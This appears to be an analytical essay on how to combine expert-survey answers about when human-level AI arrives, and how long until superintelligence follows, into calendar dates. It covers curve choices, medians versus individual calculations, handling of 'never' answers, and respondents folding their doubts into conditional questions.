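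Companies and researchers don't share a standard either. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compares four. OpenAI looks at economically valuable work, Anthropic at speeding up research, Google DeepMind at a profile of cognitive abilities, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, at how efficiently a system learns. According to leaked documents described in *Keep the Future Human*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at one point defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. Under that definition, the lag would depend partly on OpenAI's prices.

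People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about whether a machine qualifies, however capable it is, and they may not agree afterwards on when it arrived. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a real arrival would end the argument. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into growth that is already under way, so that nobody will find a bend in the growth curve even in hindsight.

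### Does a vague start matter if the lag is long?

Someone who expects slow progress after HLMI can reply that a few years' disagreement about when AI reached human level makes little difference. Suppose superintelligence, on some agreed definition, arrives in 2100, and people disagree about whether AI reached human level in 2040 or 2046. The lag is 60 years or 54, and both are longer than the two-year and thirty-year periods in the survey questions. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

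The reply works if respondents' definitions of human level would be met only a few years apart. The thirty-year answer is then fairly stable, even when the lag is short. If superintelligence came in 2047 instead of 2100, the lag would be seven years from a 2040 start or one year from a 2046 start, and the thirty-year answer would be yes either way. The two-year answer is fragile even with this small gap, because it would change from no to yes. But respondents in 2023 put HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart, more than twice the longer period in the lag question.

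## How to compute a calendar date from the answers

No respondent in either series gave a year for superintelligence, so anyone who wants one has to combine the answers about when HLMI will arrive with the answers about what follows it. Both sets of answers have to come from the same survey, because it makes no sense to add a lag counted from one definition of human level to a date for another.

### The formula

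Superintelligence exists by 2050 if HLMI arrives before then and the lag is no longer than the time left. If HLMI arrives in 2030, for example, the lag can be at most twenty years. The total chance is the sum, over each possible year for HLMI, of the chance that HLMI arrives that year multiplied by the chance that the lag is short enough.

Dana, another invented respondent, gives a 30% chance that HLMI never comes. If it does come, she thinks it will be in 2030, 2040 or 2050. Whichever year it comes, she thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of following within ten years and a 60% chance within twenty.

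| HLMI in | Chance | Years left until 2050 | Chance of a short enough lag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20 | 60% | 12% |
| 2040 | 30% | 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 2050 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Her chance of superintelligence by 2050 is therefore 24%. For any year t, the formula is

P(superintelligence by t) = Σ P(HLMI in s) × P(lag ≤ t − s, given HLMI in s),

where the sum runs over every year s up to t. Adding the products is legitimate because HLMI can arrive for the first time in only one year. The formula also assumes that superintelligence can't come before HLMI. In the 2012–13 survey this follows from the definitions, since a machine that greatly surpasses everyone in most professions can also do them as well as a typical person.

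The surveys provide only some of the formula's inputs. The formula requires the probability of HLMI arriving in each year, but the published results give only a few points on that curve. It also requires the probability of every possible lag, and respondents were asked about only two lengths. The lag probabilities can vary with the year HLMI arrives, but each respondent gave a single pair of lag answers for all arrival years.

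### A floor and a ceiling

Some conclusions don't require a curve for the lag. In the 2012–13 medians, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within thirty years. If both happen, superintelligence exists by 2070, so its chance by that year is at least 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. This is a minimum because it leaves out other ways superintelligence could exist by 2070, such as HLMI arriving in 2055 and superintelligence five years later. The 2023 ESPAI medians give at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, by 2077.

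Superintelligence has to come after HLMI, so the chance of HLMI by a given year is a ceiling on the chance of superintelligence by that year. The 2012–13 respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075, so the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at most 90%. For ESPAI, Adamczewski reports that the original method gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110, so the ceiling for 2077 is between 50% and 80%.

The ceiling depends only on the order of events, but the floor also depends on applying the 75% to futures in which HLMI comes by 2040. Respondents gave that figure for HLMI in general. If they think progress would be unusually slow after an early HLMI, the figure for those futures should be lower. In the worst case, every lag of more than 30 years follows an early HLMI. Such lags have a total probability of at most 25%, so the probability of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 50% − 25% = 25%.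 The same subtraction for ESPAI gives only 10% by 2077.

| | Floor | Floor if long lags all go with early HLMI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 survey, by 2070 | 37.5% | 25% | 90% |
| ESPAI 2023, by 2077 | 30% | 10% | between 50% and 80% |

These ranges are wide, but they rule out some readings of the surveys. Müller and Bostrom claim that superintelligence is "likely" in a few decades. If "likely" means more than 50%, the floor doesn't establish this even for 2070, almost six decades after the survey. By 2105 the floor is 67.5% (0.9 × 0.75), so the probability of superintelligence must reach 50% sometime between 2040 and 2105.

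ESPAI's answers don't guarantee even that much. The 80% chance of HLMI by 2110, multiplied by 0.6, gives a floor of 48% by 2140. The chance of HLMI by 2110 would have to be more than 83% for the floor to exceed 50%.

### Two points do not fix a median lag

A narrower answer requires a curve showing the probability that superintelligence has arrived by each year after human-level AI. The 2012–13 medians give two points on that curve, 10% after two years and 75% after thirty. The median lag is the time at which the curve reaches 50%, and these two points alone show only that it falls between two and thirty years.

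The simplest choice is to join the points with a straight line. The line rises from 10% at 2 years to 75% at 30 years and crosses 50% at about 19 years, which is the median lag.

But a straight line implies that superintelligence is as likely to arrive in year 29 as in year 3. Engineers often describe waiting times, such as the time until a part fails, with a Weibull curve, which can rise steeply at first and then flatten:

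P(lag ≤ x) = 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^k).

A Weibull curve has two adjustable numbers, so exactly one passes through both points. That curve has k ≈ 0.95 and λ ≈ 21.3 years, and it reaches 50% after about 14.5 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice for waiting times, rises even faster in the early years.

| Curve | Median lag, 2012–13 (10% and 75%) | Median lag, ESPAI 2023 (10% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
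| Straight line | 19 years | 24 years |
| Weibull | 14.5 years | 21 years |
| Log-normal | 12 years | 19 years |

The answers give no reason to prefer one row over another. A respondent who expects either an intelligence explosion or nothing might have a curve that climbs to 70% within five years and then hardly moves, unlike any of the three. Any "median lag" quoted from these surveys therefore depends on the curve chosen as well as on the respondents' opinions.

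### Why adding the medians gives too early a date

For the 2012–13 answers with the Weibull lag, the formula gives a later median year for superintelligence than adding the median lag to the median year for HLMI. The addition gives 2040 plus 14.5, or about 2054.

A rough version of the full calculation spreads the chance of HLMI evenly between the published points: 10% from 2012 to 2022, another 40% up to 2040 and another 40% up to 2075. It multiplies the chance that HLMI arrives in each year by the chance, under the same Weibull lag, that superintelligence follows by a given date, then adds up the products. The resulting chance of superintelligence is only about 39% by 2054 and reaches 50% in 2063. The remaining 10% chance, that HLMI arrives after 2075 or never, does not affect the 2063 date.

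The nine-year difference arises because the lag can be many decades longer than its median but at most 14.5 years shorter. HLMI's arrival is skewed in the same way, though to a lesser degree. If HLMI comes ten years later than its median, the lag must be less than five years to make up for it, and such short lags are uncommon. Adding the medians would work if both curves were symmetrical.

The choice among the three lag curves barely affects the date. All three give 2063 to the nearest year, even though their median lags run from 12 to 19 years, because the sum blends lags of many lengths and all the curves pass through the same two points. The assumption about what happens after year thirty matters more. In the straight-line version, the probability keeps climbing and reaches 100% after about 41 years. If it stops at 75% instead, so that superintelligence either comes within thirty years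 of HLMI or never comes, the date moves to 2069. The survey didn't ask about anything beyond thirty years, so we can't tell from the answers which assumption is closer to what respondents believe.

Both problems are much worse for ESPAI 2023. Adding the medians, 2047 and 21 years, gives 2068. The same rough calculation uses HLMI chances of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It gives superintelligence about a 35% chance by 2068 and doesn't reach 50% until the early 2090s. A smoother HLMI curve that rises faster just after 2047 would make the 50% date a few years earlier. If superintelligence never comes unless it comes within thirty years of HLMI, the chance stays below 50% until after 2110.

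A reader who knows only that the surveyed researchers expect HLMI around 2047 and think superintelligence will probably follow within thirty years could easily guess a date for superintelligence twenty years earlier than their answers imply. Most of this difference comes from the long tail of the HLMI forecast. The forecast probability of HLMI takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%.

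### Does an early HLMI go with a short lag?

All these calculations apply the same lag to every arrival year, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose HLMI will come in either 2030 or 2060, with equal chances, and a respondent gives a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within ten years. Superintelligence can arrive by 2040 only if HLMI comes in 2030, so the probability of that depends on how likely she thinks a lag of ten years or less would be in that case.

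| Lag within 10 years if HLMI comes in 2030 | Lag within 10 years if HLMI comes in 2060 | Superintelligence by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% |

The two lag chances average 50% in every row, so she would write the same figure on the form. But the derived chance for 2040 varies by a factor of four across the rows.

One reason to expect the first row is that the same facts could speed up both stages. If AI turns out to be very good at AI research, both HLMI and whatever comes after it will come sooner. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model with this kind of dependence. His central estimate was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and on that basis he gave a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year and a 50% chance to one of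 under three years. With a requirement of about 10^31, which would also bring the AI sooner, those chances rose to 40% and 70%.

Davidson's takeoff, though, runs from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. That is the period before human-level AI, so his figures don't measure the lag in the surveys. One of his arguments does apply to that lag. Some of the recent progress came from devoting a growing share of the world's chips to AI, which can't continue forever, and chip technology may be nearing its limits. Both constraints are more likely to be slowing progress if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, and they would presumably still slow it afterwards. His best guess for the stage after human level was less than a year, unless people chose to go slower, because so many AI workers would be available to do AI research.

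In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and they moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research sharply earlier as a result. Someone who accepts that evidence has reason to expect both an earlier arrival of human-level AI and a shorter lag between it and superintelligence, since the speed-up wouldn't stop at human level.

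There are also reasons to expect the bottom row. If HLMI comes early, developers may have reached it by using a large part of the world's best hardware, and further progress would have to wait for new chip factories. If it comes late because one essential idea took decades to find, computing power would probably be plentiful by then, and developers could run the new system at enormous scale within months. Uncertainty about how strictly to read "every task" has the same effect, since a looser reading makes HLMI earlier and the lag longer.

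If one model produces both dates, there is no need to assume how the arrival date and the lag are related. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs many simulations, each with its own settings for things like how good AI is at choosing research directions and how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Each run produces an arrival date and a lag from the same settings, so the results already include any dependence between the two that the settings imply. In some runs, superintelligence follows fully automated AI research within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

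Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance that it would come within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model left out, such as the automation of chip production. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the arrival of automated research but not of superintelligence, because its model doesn't separate skill at choosing research directions, which is expected to drive later progress, from skill at programming.

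The first row seems the better guess for the survey answers, mainly because AI's ability to speed up its own development could strongly affect both stages. If that row is right, assuming the same lag for every year understates the probability of superintelligence in the next few decades. But nobody asked the respondents how their lag answers would change with the arrival date, and the hardware argument is not weak.

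### One person's beliefs and a group's medians

The formula describes one person's beliefs. Using group medians in it treats the median HLMI date and the median lag answer as one respondent's views, but there may be no such respondent. An example with three more invented people shows how this can go wrong.

| | HLMI by 2040 | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 90% | 20% | 18% |
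| Farah | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Gus | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The medians of the first two columns are 50% and 75%, and their product is 37.5%, but the median of the last column is 18%. If Emil and Gus swapped their lag answers, the last column would read 81%, 37.5% and 2%, and its median would be 37.5%. The published medians, which are those of the first two columns, would not change.

Emil and Gus are plausible, since Emil might read the definition of HLMI loosely and Gus literally. Across the groups in the 2012–13 survey, however, the pattern looks more like the swapped version, because the AGI participants gave both the earliest HLMI date and by far the highest thirty-year answer. Their medians give a floor of 45% by 2070, while those of the most-cited authors give 25% by 2080, so the pooled floor of 37.5% by 2070 doesn't describe either group.

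The better method is to run the calculation separately for each respondent and then combine the results. This is possible for the 2012–13 survey because Müller and Bostrom asked everyone both questions and offered their raw data on the survey's website. For 2023, AI Impacts published the anonymised answers, but perhaps only 190 of the 282 people who answered the lag question were also asked for an HLMI date.

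No Weibull curve passes through 0% or 100%, but some people give exactly those answers. An analyst fitting curves to individuals therefore has to change them to something like 1% and 99% or use another kind of curve. The individual calculation removes the problem of Emil and Gus. But each person still gave only one pair of lag answers for all arrival years, so the calculation can't show whether a respondent thinks early HLMI goes with a short lag.

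### How much do the curves and the averaging matter?

Adamczewski examined both choices for the 2023 dates. AI Impacts had used gamma curves to produce its published dates. Like the Weibull, a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski tried replacing the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, and also tried Weibull curves and a different measure of error. The combined forecast hardly changed in any version, apparently because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

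That is reassuring for the HLMI part of a derived date, but much less so for the lag. The date questions give three points per person, which run from 10% to 90% in the version that fixes the probabilities. The lag question gives two, and for a typical respondent in 2023 the higher one is only 60%. The question doesn't cover the remaining 40% of the respondent's probability, so the result there is determined by the choice of curve.

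How the individual curves are combined matters far more. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median, which makes the forecast start later and finish earlier. In his analysis, a mean far above the median indicates skewed opinion. For full automation of labor by 2060, most respondents' probabilities are close to zero, but a few are very high and pull up the mean. He rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

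If the formula gives each respondent's chance of superintelligence by 2070, the mean of those chances is the probability one would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting her views completely. Medians have no such interpretation, and combining the median HLMI curve with the median lag curve doesn't generally produce the median of the individual results. However, a confident minority can move the mean a long way. Neither the mean nor the median is a neutral choice, so anyone who publishes a derived date should say which they used.

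The wording of the questions can affect the date more than all of this. Grace and colleagues found that people asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people asked for the years matching fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The published 2047 combines both groups. Using only the fixed-years group would move the date for the ESPAI floor of 30% to 2087, and using only the fixed-probabilities group would move it to 2070.

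Both teams asked the lag question only with fixed years, a wording that produces later HLMI dates than fixed probabilities do. If the same is true of lags, asking "how many years after HLMI until superintelligence has a 50% chance?" would have produced shorter ones. A derived date may therefore combine an HLMI forecast averaged over both wordings with a lag from the fixed-years wording alone. The 2012–13 survey fixed the probabilities in the date question and the years in the lag question, so its two answers come from different wordings.

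### What to do with "never"

In a calculation from one person's answers, any probability she gives to HLMI never existing adds nothing to the sum, as with the 30% that Dana gave to "never". Group medians don't make this adjustment, because the lag answer of someone who thinks HLMI will never exist counts as much as anyone else's. If she lowered that answer because she doubts HLMI, the multiplication counts her doubt twice.

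The teams also treated "never" differently when calculating the HLMI dates. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages, apparently including the medians. If so, the 90% date of 2075 is the median only among people who named a year. Counting "never" as later than every year would make that date later. If it moved to 2090, an arbitrary example, the derived 50% date would shift from 2063 to about 2066.

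In 2022, AI Impacts replaced answers of "never" with the latest year any other respondent had given. In 2023, it replaced them with 100 million years, and Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of that number made no difference. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the published forecast technically assumes that HLMI will come someday. HLMI in 100 million years and no HLMI at all have the same effect on a derived date in this century or the next.

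### The assumption that science continues undisturbed

Even a perfect calculation wouldn't give the chance that superintelligence will exist by a certain year, because the date question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science and the superintelligence question did not. AI Impacts described its 2022 forecast of 36.6 years as conditional on that assumption.

Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe such as war will halt research before 2040 and put HLMI out of reach for the rest of the century. She gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 assuming no such disruption, as instructed, so her overall figure is 45%. If she also gives a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years, her probability of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 33.75%, instead of at least 37.5%. Nobody can make this correction from the survey data, because neither team asked how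 likely a major disruption is.

The correction may also be needed for only part of the period. Some respondents will have allowed for a war after HLMI in their lag answers, so the dates derived from their answers assume undisturbed science only up to HLMI. Others will have carried the earlier instruction over, so their dates assume undisturbed science all the way to superintelligence.

It is also unclear whether a deliberate slowdown counts as a "major negative disruption". A treaty that paused AI development for twenty years would delay HLMI as surely as a war would, but a respondent who favoured the treaty might not call it negative. Lifland and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by explicitly making an exception for a deliberate slowdown, which leaves readers to judge how likely one is.

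## What respondents' own answers and comments reveal

All the dates derived above treat the lag answers as conditional probabilities, which is correct only if respondents assumed that HLMI would exist. At least one respondent to the 2012–13 survey seems not to have assumed this. In a comment that PT-AI published with the results, the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop wrote that, because of his doubts about HLMI, he had to answer "never" to the date question and "zero" to the lag question.

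Bishop accepted that machines might match people, and occasionally beat them, in separate, tightly defined fields. He did not think they could do most professions at once, because that would take an overall understanding that he could not imagine an algorithm having. This is a good reason to answer "never" when asked when HLMI will arrive, but it doesn't support answering "zero" to the lag question, which supposes that HLMI has been built and therefore that his argument about algorithms was wrong. Bishop lowered his lag answer because he doubted that HLMI would ever exist.

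It's hard to say what he should have written instead. A conditional probability is the joint probability divided by the probability of the condition, P(H and S) / P(H). For someone who gives HLMI no chance, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To give an answer, he would have had to imagine that he was wrong about what computers can do, and then guess how fast AI would improve.

Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, found it odd to "force non-believers to assume the future existence of HLMI" and expected this to make the answers very difficult to interpret. Unlike Bishop, he didn't reveal how he had answered, but he had clearly noticed the instruction and so could have followed it.

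Only these two of about seventy published comments discuss the assumption. The problem may be more common than this suggests, because commenting was optional and anyone who let doubt affect their answer without noticing would have had nothing to report.

Some doubters never answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They quote his refusal as characteristic, although they had asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. They wrote again to 28 other non-respondents and got three replies, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But three people are very few, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their HLMI dates. If people like Dreyfus would have answered "zero", their absence made the published lag figures higher.

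### How much doubt was there to fold in?

The "never" boxes in the 2012–13 date question give a rough measure of how likely respondents thought HLMI was ever to arrive. Respondents could tick "never" separately for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Ticking it for 90% meant that they thought the chance would never reach 90%, not that HLMI was impossible. The ticks therefore place each person's estimate in a range, assuming that everyone answered and that anyone who ticked "never" for a lower figure also ticked it for the higher ones.

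| "Never" ticked for | Chance that HLMI ever exists | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 90% or more | 142 |
| 90% only | 50% to 90% | 21 |
| 50% and 90% | 10% to 50% | 5 |
| All three | Under 10% | 2 |

Twenty-eight people (16.5%) ticked "never" for 90%, and seven of them (4.1%) also ticked it for 50%. Even if everyone's true figure was at the bottom of the range their answers allowed, the average chance of HLMI would be about 82%.

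A respondent who let doubt that HLMI will ever exist affect her answer would have lowered it by at most the probability she gave to HLMI never existing, so such doubt can't have lowered the mean answer by more than 18 percentage points. The mean thirty-year answer was 62%, so even if every respondent had fully counted her doubt, the mean without it would have been at most 80%. With figures nearer the middle of each range (95%, 70%, 30% and 5%), it would have been about 70%.

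The limit isn't strict. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to ignore major disruptions when estimating when HLMI would arrive, so respondents could also have had doubts about war or collapse that the table doesn't include. A respondent who gave HLMI a 70% chance might also have written "zero" out of irritation with the question, which would lower the answer far more than their doubt justified. But simply counting doubts about HLMI in the answer can't explain most of the gap between 62% and 100%.

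In the same survey, about 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. This figure is less useful than it looks, because anyone who believed that should also have ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, and only two people did.

Ziemke complained that the list had no option for merely doubting that anyone would achieve HLMI, so people with moderate doubts may have ticked the stronger statement instead. The counts fit this explanation, since 30 people ticked that statement and 28 ticked "never" for 90%. However, Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on this option, and if it measured scepticism, the AGI participants should have ticked it much less often than the rest. Some people may have meant only that no single method would be enough.

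The survey's last question about AI offers another rough limit. It also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, then asked them to divide 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. A doubter couldn't lower all five figures, so she would most naturally have expressed her doubt by choosing "more or less neutral", since a machine that never exists has no impact. That option got 17% on average, but much of this must have come from people who expected a neutral outcome. It got 12% from the AGI participants and between 19% and 23% from the other groups. The difference could be because the other groups had more doubters who ignored the assumption, or because they expected less dramatic effects.

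### Counting the same doubt twice

Folding doubt about HLMI into the lag answer does more harm when somebody uses that answer to compute a date. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 60% chance and thinks that, if HLMI arrives, superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within thirty years. She should answer 75%, but if she folds in her doubt about HLMI, she answers 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

That 45% is her joint probability. An analyst who mistakes it for her conditional probability will multiply it by the 60% chance of HLMI a second time and get 27%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of doubt.

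| Her chance of HLMI | Correct lag answer | Answer with doubt folded in (also the correct joint probability) | Joint probability an analyst would compute from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 75% | 45% | 27% |
| 30% | 75% | 22.5% | 7% |

In the 2012–13 survey, 142 people gave HLMI at least a 90% chance, and the mistake would lower their answers by a few percentage points. It would seriously distort the answers of the seven who gave it less than a 50% chance, but seven out of 170 can't move the median far.

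Folding in doesn't change the ratio between a respondent's two-year and thirty-year answers if she lowers both by the same factor. If she means 10% and 75% but writes 6% and 45%, both pairs imply about a 13% chance that superintelligence arrives in the first two years, given that it arrives within thirty. Folding in therefore can't make a respondent who expects a fast takeoff look like one who expects steady progress, as long as the reader compares her two answers.

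### Low answers from people who accepted the assumption

A low answer may also come from answering the question as asked. Bridget Cooper, another respondent in 2012–13, wondered what a machine could learn once it was better than people, "since we only learn from others". She wrote that it would have to find life elsewhere. Her argument is disputable, since scientists learn a good deal from experiments, but it concerns what happens after HLMI, so assuming HLMI doesn't weaken it.

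An anonymous respondent argued similarly that even brilliant people are limited by how much experience they can absorb, and was not convinced that very fast computers could be "better at being people than people are". David Davenport thought machines could in principle do nothing that people can't, because people are already general-purpose learners, but that machines would outperform people through speed, memory and communication. He could reasonably have given a low or a high answer, depending on whether he thought greater speed was enough to "greatly surpass" the best human professionals.

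Pei Wang doubted that machines would match people profession by profession, but he believed that AGI was achievable. A low answer from him to the lag question would therefore have had little to do with doubt that AI can succeed.

These comments, such as Cooper's, differ from Bishop's because their reasons would still hold in a world with HLMI. Many objections are harder to sort by this test. Benjamin Kuipers warned of "unknown unknowns", comparing AI to the programme for mechanising mathematics that Kurt Gödel's theorem upset in the 1930s. Kuipers was writing about whether and when HLMI would arrive, but an unexpected barrier could just as well appear after it. A respondent who accepted the assumption and then gave 50% because of such barriers would have answered properly.

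The comments don't show what percentages their writers gave, so they can't establish how many low answers were of each kind. But they make it unreasonable to assume that a low answer must be a mistake.

The group results slightly favour sincere disagreement as the explanation. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy, and Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at their conference. If the groups had differed because respondents let their doubts lower their lag answers, this group's answers should have been the lowest. But its thirty-year median of 60% was slightly above those of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. The differences are small, though, and the most determined sceptics in the group may have refused to take part, as Dreyfus did.

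The AGI participants' 90% is harder to interpret, because people who work on general AI are likely to be confident both that HLMI will come and that much will follow. But the most-cited authors would have had to fold a lot of doubt about HLMI into their answers to explain the whole gap between that 90% and their 50%. Someone who believed 90% and wrote 50% would have to give HLMI only a 56% chance of arriving, and so should have ticked "never" when asked for the date by which HLMI was 90% likely. The published results don't give those ticks by group. Unless about half of the most-cited authors had this much doubt, most of the gap must have another cause.

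The wide spread of answers is consistent with respondents either setting aside their doubts that HLMI will arrive or factoring them in. Even among respondents without such doubts, one who expects a feedback loop in AI research could answer 95%, and one who expects a plateau could answer 10%. If strong doubters factored in their doubts, there would be more low answers.

### What a zero means

Bishop's answer of "zero" is a reason to look for other zeros, especially in ESPAI, which has many more respondents and no published count of "never" answers. Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 answers to the lag question, but their text gives only the medians, not the share of respondents who answered 0%.

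That share would need careful interpretation anyway. A zero for two years is an ordinary answer, since many people think nothing could move that fast. A zero for thirty years is more suspicious, but respondents who multiply their true answer by their probability of HLMI get zero only if one of those numbers is zero. For example, someone who gives HLMI a 40% chance and superintelligence a 50% chance of following would write 20%. Counting zeros would therefore identify people who think HLMI is impossible, reject the question or think AI will stall, but it would miss most of those who lower their answers because they moderately doubt that HLMI will arrive.

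Rounding adds to the confusion. In a footnote to AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace writes that many answers of 0% and 1% to the survey's questions on human extinction might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. The same could be true of the lag answers.

For ESPAI, the question about a tenfold speed-up in technology is better evidence. It opens with the same assumption, and half of the people who answered it in 2023 gave 80% or more for thirty years. Anyone who lowered their answer because they doubted HLMI would arrive, and still wrote 80%, must have given HLMI at least an 80% chance. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the people who answered the lag question should have had similar views about HLMI. If a respondent who gave HLMI an 80% chance made the same adjustment and wrote the median lag answer of 60%, her answer without it would have been 75%, which is noticeably higher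 but still far from certainty.

This comparison works only if people treated the two questions alike, and their wording differs slightly. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the speed-up question has "How likely do you then think it is" but the lag question has "How likely do you think it is". The word "then", which Müller and Bostrom had included, ties the answer to the assumption that HLMI will exist. If its absence led people to factor in their doubt about HLMI on the lag question alone, that could explain why superintelligence got 60% and the speed-up got 80%. A respondent who meant 80% both times would write 60% on the lag question if she gave HLMI a 75% chance. But that is a lot of doubt for a typical respondent, and it would be surprising if leaving out one short word made most people ignore an instruction in the sentence before.

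### How AI Impacts tested its questions

A researcher can catch the mistake of folding in with a think-aloud test, in which a volunteer takes the survey while explaining what each question seems to mean and how she is arriving at her answer. A volunteer who said "I'd go for 70%, but we may never get there, so 50%" would reveal the mistake. According to AI Impacts, the ESPAI team tested and refined its questions this way. For the questions added in 2023, Grace and colleagues mention a series of interviews with AI researchers and students.

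This is good practice, and it makes a widespread misunderstanding of the lag question less likely. But the team hasn't published how many volunteers there were or what they said about that question. Testers also tend to notice the problems they expect, and a volunteer who lowered her figure without saying so would have seemed like any other cautious forecaster.

AI Impacts also collected comments from actual respondents. The 2016 questionnaire was set up to invite about a tenth of them, chosen at random, to explain how they had interpreted the questions about an intelligence explosion, and another tenth to name the considerations behind their answers. Some of these comments could be from ESPAI's equivalents of Bishop and Ziemke, but neither the 2023 paper nor AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey reports them. There may not be many, because if the same proportions applied in 2023, fewer than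 thirty of the 282 people who answered the lag question would have been asked how they interpreted it, and commenting was optional.

Another hypothetical question caused trouble despite testing. ESPAI asked respondents to imagine that AI research had received half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Someone who thought that half the researchers would have made half the progress was to write "50". The medians for 2022 look sensible, ranging from 25% less progress with half the research effort to 60% less if computing costs had fallen only about half as far on a logarithmic scale.

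For every input, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% in 2023 than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% for funding would mean that laboratories with half the money would have achieved nothing in ten years. A respondent might give that answer if she overlooked the word "half" and imagined no funding at all.

Overlooking "half" is a similar mistake to overlooking "assume that HLMI will exist", since in both cases the respondent drops the supposition and answers an easier question. But the halved-inputs question is much more awkward, because it asks for a loss instead of an amount, and about a past that everyone knows did not happen. Some people may have imagined the halving correctly and then become confused about the scale. The strange answers are therefore only slight evidence that researchers ignored the assumption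 about HLMI, though they are a good reason not to take every 0% in ESPAI literally.

Answers to the date questions contained clearer errors. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 of about 2,750 participants because the probability they gave for reaching a milestone by a certain year fell for later years, which is impossible. It discarded other answers because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, as if dividing 100% among separate periods. Someone who read the lag question that way would take "within thirty years" to mean between year two and year thirty. If they had already put 10% on the first two years, they would then write 50% instead of 60%.

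Grace and colleagues report no invalid answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion. That makes typing errors and impossible numbers less of a concern, but a check for invalid answers could not detect respondents who included their doubt in the percentage they gave, because the percentage would still be valid.

### The comparison that could settle it

The direct way to check whether doubt about HLMI lowered people's lag answers is to compare doubters' answers with everyone else's. The 2012–13 survey is well suited to this because all respondents received both questions and the "never" boxes identify the doubters. If everyone lowered their answers to reflect their doubt, then under the middling figures for doubt used earlier, the 28 people who ticked "never" for 90% should have given thirty-year answers about 25 points lower on average than the other 142. Given how widely the answers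 vary, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points, so even this small survey could detect an effect of that size.

Such a gap wouldn't quite prove that respondents failed to follow the instruction, because people who are pessimistic about reaching HLMI may be just as pessimistic about what comes after it. They would then give low answers even if they followed the instruction.

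High answers from doubters would be more conclusive. If a respondent factors her doubt that HLMI will arrive into her lag answer, that answer cannot exceed the probability she gives HLMI. So a respondent who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI but gave superintelligence a 70% chance of following within thirty years must have accepted the question's assumption that HLMI exists. A handful of such answers among the seven strongest doubters would be good evidence that at least some sceptics can answer the question as asked.

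Müller and Bostrom came close to making this check. They looked for connections between the research approaches people ticked and their later predictions, and found no relevant ones. If the 30 people who ticked "no method" had given much lower answers to the lag question, this comparison might have shown it. But the only example Müller and Bostrom give concerns the date of HLMI, they report no figures, and ticking "no method" is a poor measure of doubt.

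In their paper, they also promise the raw data on the survey's website. In November 2026, the text of PT-AI's *AI Polls* page had a heading and a reference to the paper, but no sign of a data file. Anyone who wants to run the comparison on the 2012–13 answers may have to ask the authors for the data.

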